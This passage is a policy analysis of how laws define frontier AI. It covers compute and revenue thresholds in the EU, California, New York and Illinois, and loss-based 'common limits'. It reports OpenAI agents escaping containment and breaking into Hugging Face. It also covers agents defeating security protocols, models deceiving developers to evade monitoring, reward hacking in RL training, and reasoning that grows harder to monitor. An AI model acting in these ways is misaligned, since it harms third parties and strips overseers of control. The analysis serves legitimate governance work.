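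Distillation is a weaker objection to a threshold meant only to identify new capabilities. A distilled model gets most of its ability from an existing model, so distillation alone lets developers reproduce a capability with less compute but doesn't create a new one. A developer can get around this limit by distilling a model it has never released or by training the small model further. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5, a larger model that o3 outperforms.

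### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can make two models from the same pretraining run very different. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, counting only pretraining compute would give them all the same total.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives scores for some of them on a capability index that Anthropic uses: 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. Their pretraining losses are almost identical. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them, but scores only 137. Anthropic's own models show the same thing on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss. Kaplan considers this a drawback for anyone who wants to use pretraining loss as a limit.

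Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance gains of early reasoning models were equivalent to those from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this gain, because these models also use more computation when answering.

Heim and Koessler gave two more reasons, besides the small amount of compute involved, for not counting training done after pretraining. The known scaling laws, which predict performance from compute, applied to pretraining, and developers often fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep updating the measurement. But they also reported that improvements after pretraining, which include more than fine-tuning, could raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Using a little more compute after pretraining can therefore make a model much more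 capable.

That is also why the EU's broader rule, which counts reinforcement learning, solves only part of the problem. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 20% in reinforcement learning, the total is 9.6 × 10^24. This is still below the 10^25 threshold, even if the model now performs like one trained with ten times as much compute. Counting reinforcement learning would matter much more if developers used as much compute for it as for pretraining, because the total would then be double the pretraining compute.

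### Extra computation when answering

A trained model can often do better on a hard problem by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This uses more inference compute, the computation a model needs to produce its outputs. Training compute thresholds don't count it, because serving users isn't training.

According to a comment on Scher's article, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the benchmark index with extended reasoning and 41 without it, although the training compute was the same. Performance typically rises with the logarithm of the amount of reasoning, so each equal gain multiplies the cost. However, the price of a given capability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so the same long answers soon become affordable.

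The same paper cites an estimate that one or two extra orders of magnitude of training compute can save about one order of magnitude of inference compute. If the trade also works in reverse, a developer could train with a tenth of the leader's compute or less and still match the best model by using up to ten times as much compute on each answer. Its training compute would then be at or below a threshold set at one-tenth of the leader's.

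A performance rule can detect such a model, but its result depends on how much computation the tester allows. If the best model scored 52 and the margin were five points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be frontier only with extended reasoning. A workable rule has to specify how much computation to allow for each answer, or require developers to test at the highest setting they offer. Even the second option could miss the higher performance a customer gets by running the model many times and choosing the best result.

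Inference can also become part of training when a developer has a model reason at length, keeps the good answers, and trains the next version on them. The EU would treat these answers as private synthetic data, so its rule counts the compute used to generate them, which a pretraining-only count would miss.

### Objections to compute thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so a fixed compute threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and soon go out of date. Hooker recommended, among other things, replacing static thresholds with dynamic ones.

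Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified some real difficulties but misjudged what a threshold is for. They see training compute as an initial filter that regulators can use to identify which developers should notify them and test their models. The test results then help determine which safeguards are necessary. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check a developer's compute figures. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

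Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, because a more precise test can later exempt them. It is a much weaker answer for efficient or distilled models that fall below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to give them the second test. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and leave part of that problem to other laws.

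They also consider "effective compute", which multiplies a run's training compute by the efficiency gained since a baseline date. It would track capability better, but they think it is too hard to measure, and the newer estimates support that view. With Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year, two years of efficiency gains could multiply effective compute by anywhere from 4 to 2,500, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same run by a factor of more than 600.

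Caputo wrote *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* early in 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. Caputo argued that laws built around such runs would become less effective if developers turned to reasoning instead, and that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold might miss the real source of new capabilities unless regulators stretched the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, stretched it to include compute used for reinforcement learning and some synthetic data, but not for answering users.

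Pretraining hasn't ended either. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. So Caputo seems right that other methods are becoming more important, but premature if the claim was that pretraining would stop contributing.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes between inference for users and inference during training. If developers mainly scale up inference for users, a model's abilities depend on how much its users spend, and training compute thresholds lose much of their purpose. The effect of scaling up inference during training is harder to predict, because training on the results of long reasoning could make the models themselves much better.

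Some of these objections are weaker against a relative compute threshold, because an improvement that every developer shares does little to change which models it covers. If reinforcement learning makes every model perform as if it had ten times the compute, the largest runs still produce the best models and a one-tenth margin covers the same ones. Shared improvements do undermine a fixed compute threshold, because the performance of a model trained with exactly that much compute keeps improving.

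The main problem is that developers differ in efficiency. If the threshold is one-tenth of the leader's compute, a developer more than ten times as efficient as the leader can match its performance while staying below the threshold. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others among smaller models, and that efficiency varied by a factor of 41 between a single developer's better and worse models. Gaps that large are probably rarer at the frontier, where compute explained most of the performance, but a single such model would defeat the rule's purpose.

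Hooker's more basic objection, that compute is a poor measure of risk, applies fully to relative compute thresholds. It also partly applies to relative performance thresholds, since a model can be dangerous without being close to the best. A performance rule would catch the efficient and distilled models that a compute rule misses. It would also catch models that rely on long reasoning, if the tests allowed enough compute for each answer. The regulator could apply it only after training, however, and would have to know which models to test. That is easy while a few well-known companies produce all the leading models, but Caputo expects the number of companies producing them to grow if scale stops being the main barrier.

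## 2025 to 2026: American state laws and the dispute over 10^25 or 10^26

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty for large training runs, but state legislatures kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, when *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, compared them. The three laws now define a frontier model the same way. In December 2026, a California legislator introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the threshold to 10^25. Three days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that most of the models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

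### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The developer has to count operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, whereas the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate it if the data is private.

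Because later training counts, whether a model is covered can depend on how it was built. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning to make version 1. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. If the developer makes version 2 by training version 1 with another 1.5 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and version 2 is a frontier model. If the developer instead applies 1.5 × 10^25 of new reinforcement learning to the original pretrained model, version 2 totals 9.5 × 10^25 and is exempt, even if it is just as capable.

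A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model using that much compute themselves. A startup that fine-tunes another company's very large open-weight model therefore isn't a frontier developer.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

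New York's definition has changed the most. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a distilled model could qualify with about one-fourteenth of the compute needed by a model trained from scratch.

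Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation rule with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The center says Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also match that language.

| Law or bill | Test for a frontier model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the strictest duties |
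| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | As in California | As in California |
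| California AB 1 (bill) | Over 10^25 operations | Over $100 million a year on frontier research and development, for the strictest duties |

The amendments simplified compliance for companies that operate in several states, although some differences remain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, notes that the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on severity. But the amendments also removed the distillation rule, the only provision in any of these laws that dealt directly with small models made from large ones.

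### Who can move California's line

SB 53 combines a fixed threshold with a relative goal. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "frontier model" continues to describe models at the frontier of AI development. The department can't change the threshold, which stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend its own threshold by delegated act.

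An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, so that the bill would keep up with the technology, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several concessions to the bill's opponents, along with an increase in the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

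The department has to consider how early and how easily a developer could tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders could verify this. Training compute does well on the first two counts because a developer can estimate it before a run. Outside verification is harder because developers usually keep their compute figures secret.

### Testing the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that frontier rules should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research and development. They argued that tests based on individual models go out of date as training methods change, and that much of the risk comes from how a company operates. A law covering the whole company can deal with its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its decisions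 about testing, without first having to classify each model.

A developer-level test also avoids most of the counting problems in a compute rule. A company with $20 billion in revenue stays covered even if it trains its best model with a tenth of the compute. Nobody has to work out whether a new version came from the old version or from the original pretrained model. Smaller companies know early that they are exempt.

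Such a test misses the small developer with a dangerous model. Revenue and research spending indicate which companies are likely to reach new capabilities first, which is useful if the government mainly wants early notice. They are a much weaker guide to who can reproduce an old capability, because efficiency gains and distillation keep making that cheaper.

California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that SB 53 drew on. It described general developer-level thresholds as undesirable and favored compute thresholds, ideally combined with other measures.

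SB 53 applies a compute test first and then a revenue test. The revenue test can therefore reduce a company's duties, but it can't extend the law to models below 10^26 operations or to companies that train only such models. A small developer of a model above the threshold still has the basic duties, while a very rich developer whose models are all below it has none. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, if a regulator used it alone, would exempt the small developer and cover the rich one.

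A fixed revenue test needs updating for much the same reason as a fixed compute threshold. As the AI industry grows, more companies will pass $500 million in revenue, including some whose models are far behind the best. The legislature, however, removed the power to update the test by regulation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the company's containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could mean the model was below the compute threshold, the harm wasn't serious enough, or both.

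The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
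- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The break-in doesn't seem to have injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. If it didn't, the harm definition excludes it from the first three categories, regardless of the model's training compute. Losing control of a model doesn't meet that definition by itself, even if the model attacks another company.

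Only the fourth category might have applied, because it doesn't require any injury. That depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just getting past its defenses, and whether their behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. People could reasonably disagree about both. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her bill AB 1, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), calls it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents, including this one, met the threshold.

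The compute threshold could also have excluded the incident, because all four categories concern frontier models. If the model behind the agents was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in under any of them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the model's training compute, and the state doesn't seem to have published its reasoning, so the harm definition is the better-supported explanation.

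State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill had the same 10^26 line and an additional cost test, so its compute test was, if anything, narrower. But it defined a safety incident much more broadly. An incident only had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way that no user had requested. If SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, it would have been because of this broader definition.

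### Frontier models under the frontier line

Anthropic's disclosures raised a more direct problem for the compute threshold. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The figures include reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted, so these models stay below the threshold even under SB 53's broad way of counting compute.

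These models therefore aren't frontier models under the three states' shared definition. California's SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for them. If one got out of control and killed someone, that wouldn't be a critical safety incident under the law, because such incidents must involve a frontier model.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because a company that meets the revenue test needs to have trained only one model above the threshold. If Vladimir Nesov is right that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, are below the threshold, the law covers the company but exempts several of its best-known models.

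This is a serious gap given the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A government has most to learn about models that advance the frontier. The 2025 forecasts mainly suggested that a threshold of 10^26 would eventually cover too many models. Anthropic's figures show that it can also miss some of the most important ones while covering larger but less capable models.

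A relative compute threshold wouldn't necessarily have done better. If the threshold were one-tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be 5 × 10^25. That would include Claude models trained with just under 10^26 FLOP but miss any trained with far less. If a company had secretly completed a run of 10^27 FLOP and a regulator knew about it, the threshold would be 10^26, the same as under SB 53.

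Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, while compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because much of that compute goes to experiments. SB 53 doesn't clearly count these experiments towards any particular model, and a company can run thousands of them and then train a leading model with less than 10^26 FLOP. This strengthens the case for looking at a developer's total research spending, which would include the experiments.

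backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If companies can reach the frontier with fairly small runs, clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A group with enough chips for 10^26 FLOP would still need Anthropic's methods and data to do this. But those methods could spread, and a fixed threshold would not show when that happened.

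### California's review and AB 1

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and to AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the main recommendations, which include mandatory independent testing, broader incident reporting, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to limit AI that designs its own successors. None of these would change the compute threshold. One proposal would set baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow. Taken literally, those standards wouldn't need a frontier test, although the stricter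 duties still would.

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, that it lowers the model threshold to 10^25 FLOP. He also reports that AB 1 and SB 27, a bill from the same day, together carry out the review's recommendations. Both bills go further than the review in places, so the lower threshold didn't necessarily come from the review.

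AB 1 also changes the company test. A large frontier developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, in place of one with more than $500 million in revenue. Large developers would have to accept evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company. (SB 27 applies to a smaller group, developers that spend more than $1 billion a year and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*.)

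The combined effect of these changes is easiest to see with some invented companies.

| Company | Largest run (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual frontier R&D spending | Under SB 53 | Under AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Large | Large |
| New laboratory with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Large |
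| Efficient rival | 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $800 million | Not covered | Large |
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $40 million | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Retailer with a small AI team | 2 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $40 million | Not covered | Basic duties |

The clearest improvement is in the treatment of the efficient rival. SB 53 doesn't cover it at all, although the rival's models might be as good as the leader's. Research spending is probably a better test than revenue, since a company like the new laboratory can train very large models for years before it sells much. The retailer's huge revenue doesn't make it a large frontier developer under AB 1, because only its frontier AI spending counts.

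But research spending is harder to measure than revenue. A company has to decide how much of the cost of its chips to count as research if it also uses them to serve customers, and which of its researchers to count as working on frontier AI. Companies that spend close to $100 million would have an incentive to classify some of that spending as something else. These choices wouldn't matter for the largest developers, which spend many times that amount.

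According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, AB 1 would also expand incident reporting to include loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026, and would require a report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger. Closing the reporting gap requires both this broader definition of an incident and a threshold of 10^25. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, a break-in similar to the Hugging Face one would still go unreported if a more efficient model carried it out. Lowering the threshold alone would not be enough, because under the old definition a developer would rarely have to report a break-in that injured nobody.

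If the bill passes in this form, the states will no longer share a definition. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be a frontier model in California but not in New York or Illinois. The number of covered models would also rise sharply, as the increase from 2 to 25 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list suggests.

### Would 10^25 sweep in startups?

In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post on X, in which he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

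Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. On this view, Anthropic's bill would protect established companies, including Anthropic, from cheaper competitors.

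Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison with 10^27. If several leading Claude models took somewhat less than 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 is less than one order of magnitude below them, which is within the margin of Kumar and Manning's one-tenth rule. The same threshold is two orders of magnitude below a run of 10^27, a wider margin than any they considered. Sacks and Anthropic partly disagreed about which models to use as the reference, although neither proposed a relative threshold.

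Sacks has a better argument about cost. Even if a run of 10^25 FLOP costs several times Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $7 million, a well-funded startup can afford it, and the price will probably keep falling. The 12 developers above that threshold in mid-2025 were far from being most of Silicon Valley, but Sacks wrote "eventually", and a fixed threshold covers more companies as computation gets cheaper.

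How much this matters depends mainly on the company test. Without one, a startup with one model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have the same duties as OpenAI. If the strict duties apply only to large developers, a low compute line does little harm to startups. AB 1's cutoff of $100 million a year is perhaps 14 times the cost of a single run at 10^25 FLOP, at Heim and Koessler's price. Smaller companies above the compute line would still have some duties, including incident reporting, so Sacks's concern still partly applies. Mowshowitz argues that AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, and would therefore disadvantage the leaders that critics expect them to favor.

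A company test also lets a regulator lower the compute threshold to include efficient models from leading companies while sparing other companies. Without the test, a regulator who wants to avoid covering many small companies has to keep the threshold high, and so misses those models. The drawback of the test is that an efficient model from a small company gets only light oversight, even if it is dangerous.

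The Center for Data Innovation rejects both numbers. It argues that Congress should direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question. Such a definition would treat two equally capable models the same even if one took a tenth as much compute. It would therefore cover Anthropic's efficient models, distilled models, and models shrunk by other means, such as pruning, which removes less useful parts of a network.

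But the center also wants the category to stay relatively small, and a definition tied to a constant level of danger will cover more models each year as training gets cheaper. The testing body could keep the category small by raising the capability threshold, but that would exempt models that are still dangerous.

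## 2026: measuring the frontier by performance in order to pace it

The laws described so far define frontier AI to decide which developers must report or take precautions. In late 2026, AI companies and California legislators turned to limiting how fast the frontier advances, which they call pacing. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, until people can no longer oversee it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety.

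Anyone who wants to limit the pace of frontier AI development has to measure where the frontier is. Training compute doesn't work well for this, because algorithms keep improving and several models at the 2026 frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without slowing down and still never exceed that figure in a single run. The main alternatives are therefore pretraining loss, capability indices and the share of AI research that AI does.

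### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, how well a model predicts should be a good guide to what it can do, including things nobody has thought to test.

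A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = the average of −log(p) over a text the model hasn't seen

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

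OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the unreleased model.

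Most of the fall is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because the sample of code was small and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens.

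Pachocki connects levels of loss with abilities. Models below about 0.8 brought transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and he expects more at 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects existing methods of checking models for bad behavior to work less well by then. His proposal is that developers agree on "common limits", which would work roughly like this:

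1. Developers choose a first limit, based on loss and other measurements.
2. They choose a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.
3. Nobody crosses the limit until researchers reach the milestone.
4. Developers then agree on the next limit and the next milestone.

Each limit is a fixed threshold on performance instead of compute. Unlike a relative threshold, it moves when safety research succeeds, not when somebody trains a better model.

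There isn't much time to agree on the first one. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from 0.732, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, it would have taken a year and a half.

The milestones may be harder to settle than the measure. Replying to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find out soon. A limit without an achievable milestone would amount to an indefinite halt, which developers may be reluctant to promise.

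### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed with Pachocki about the aim and much of the case for loss. Loss condenses broad ability into one number, it doesn't hit a ceiling the way benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. It also helps forecast how strong the finished model will be. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

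The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports them. The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two companies' losses are on different scales.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
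| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Among the Fable models, the relationship between loss and ability isn't stable either. Loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to 5.1 and by 0.011 from 5.1 to 5.2, yet each step added nearly five points to the index. Loss still tracks the general direction of ability over longer periods. All the Claude models at 0.25 or below are far ahead of the ones at 0.279, though reinforcement learning presumably explains part of that gap too.

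Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or measure the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. Understating a model's score on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage it on purpose.

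Kaplan's comparison seems right for released models. It is weaker for internal ones, which no customer has tried. A company could test such a model with little computation per answer, and outsiders would have no product to compare with the score.

The third drawback is that developers who reached the limit would probably take a smaller pretrained model and apply much more reinforcement learning to it, or move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means.

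Kaplan's evidence comes from four models that Anthropic put through the same later training and then an automated audit for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could partly explain its good score.

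Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it can let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat harder to read, so Pachocki wants a successor to monitoring written reasoning. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too, and that capping pretraining alone is the greater danger. This seems to me the least settled part of the disagreement, since neither company has compared the two risks directly.

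Lorica (2026) raises a related problem in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train, and the next model after the pause might then be a much larger jump than usual.

Kaplan proposes instead that developers track several measures. They would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, would test unreleased models. He also supports waiting some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI, according to oaoage. Unlike Pachocki's proposal, Kaplan's doesn't use the measurements to set a threshold at which anyone has to stop.

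### Why losses from different companies don't compare

At face value, the curves show a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't mean Fable predicts text three times as well.

One reason is the size of the tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same file, and each has a total loss of 600. If one company's method splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,500, their average losses per token are 0.60 and 0.40. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's average. This is easy to correct by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, as OpenAI staff quickly pointed out.

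The test text is a bigger problem, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is more predictable than other code. A fair comparison requires a common text. If the companies published one, it would soon end up in training data, and models would predict it well because they had already seen it. An outside evaluator could keep a text secret and run every company's models on it, but would need access to their pretrained models.

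Without a common text, a relative threshold based on loss doesn't work. To apply a rule covering every model "within 0.02 of the best", a regulator would have to know which model is best, and the published figures don't show that. A regulator could instead compare each company's models with its own earlier ones. For example, a rule might forbid a company to go more than 0.03 below the loss of its last approved model. But this limit would give Anthropic much more room than OpenAI, because 0.03 is about the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's November model, while on Anthropic's scale it is more than the whole improvement from Fable 5 to Anthropic's November model.

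Percentages would be fairer, but they don't fully solve this. Some of the loss on any text comes from choices no model could predict, such as a programmer's choice of variable name, and that part differs between texts. According to Kaplan, only the shapes of the two curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Loss is therefore useful for noticing that progress has sped up, but it doesn't show who is ahead.

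### What an index measures, and when it runs out of tests

A capability index can put different companies' models on one scale because they take overlapping sets of tests. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which relates a model's ability to its expected score. In symbols, with C for the model's ability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and a for how steeply scores rise:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

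Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. The units are arbitrary, and are set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

The method has trouble separating models that score near the top of a benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 160 would score 73%. Models with abilities of 200 and 210 would score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference of about two questions on a 500-question test, which a few badly written questions could hide. If the best models do this well on every test, the index can show that they are very able but not which of them is ahead, or by how much. Uncertainty about the best models matters most if the rule compares everyone with the best.

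The solution is to keep adding harder tests, which takes time and money. Adding tests can also change an unchanged model's score, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when new results arrive. A new benchmark could therefore put a company over a legal threshold. A regulator could avoid this by freezing one version of the index for a set period, but it would then be using older tests.

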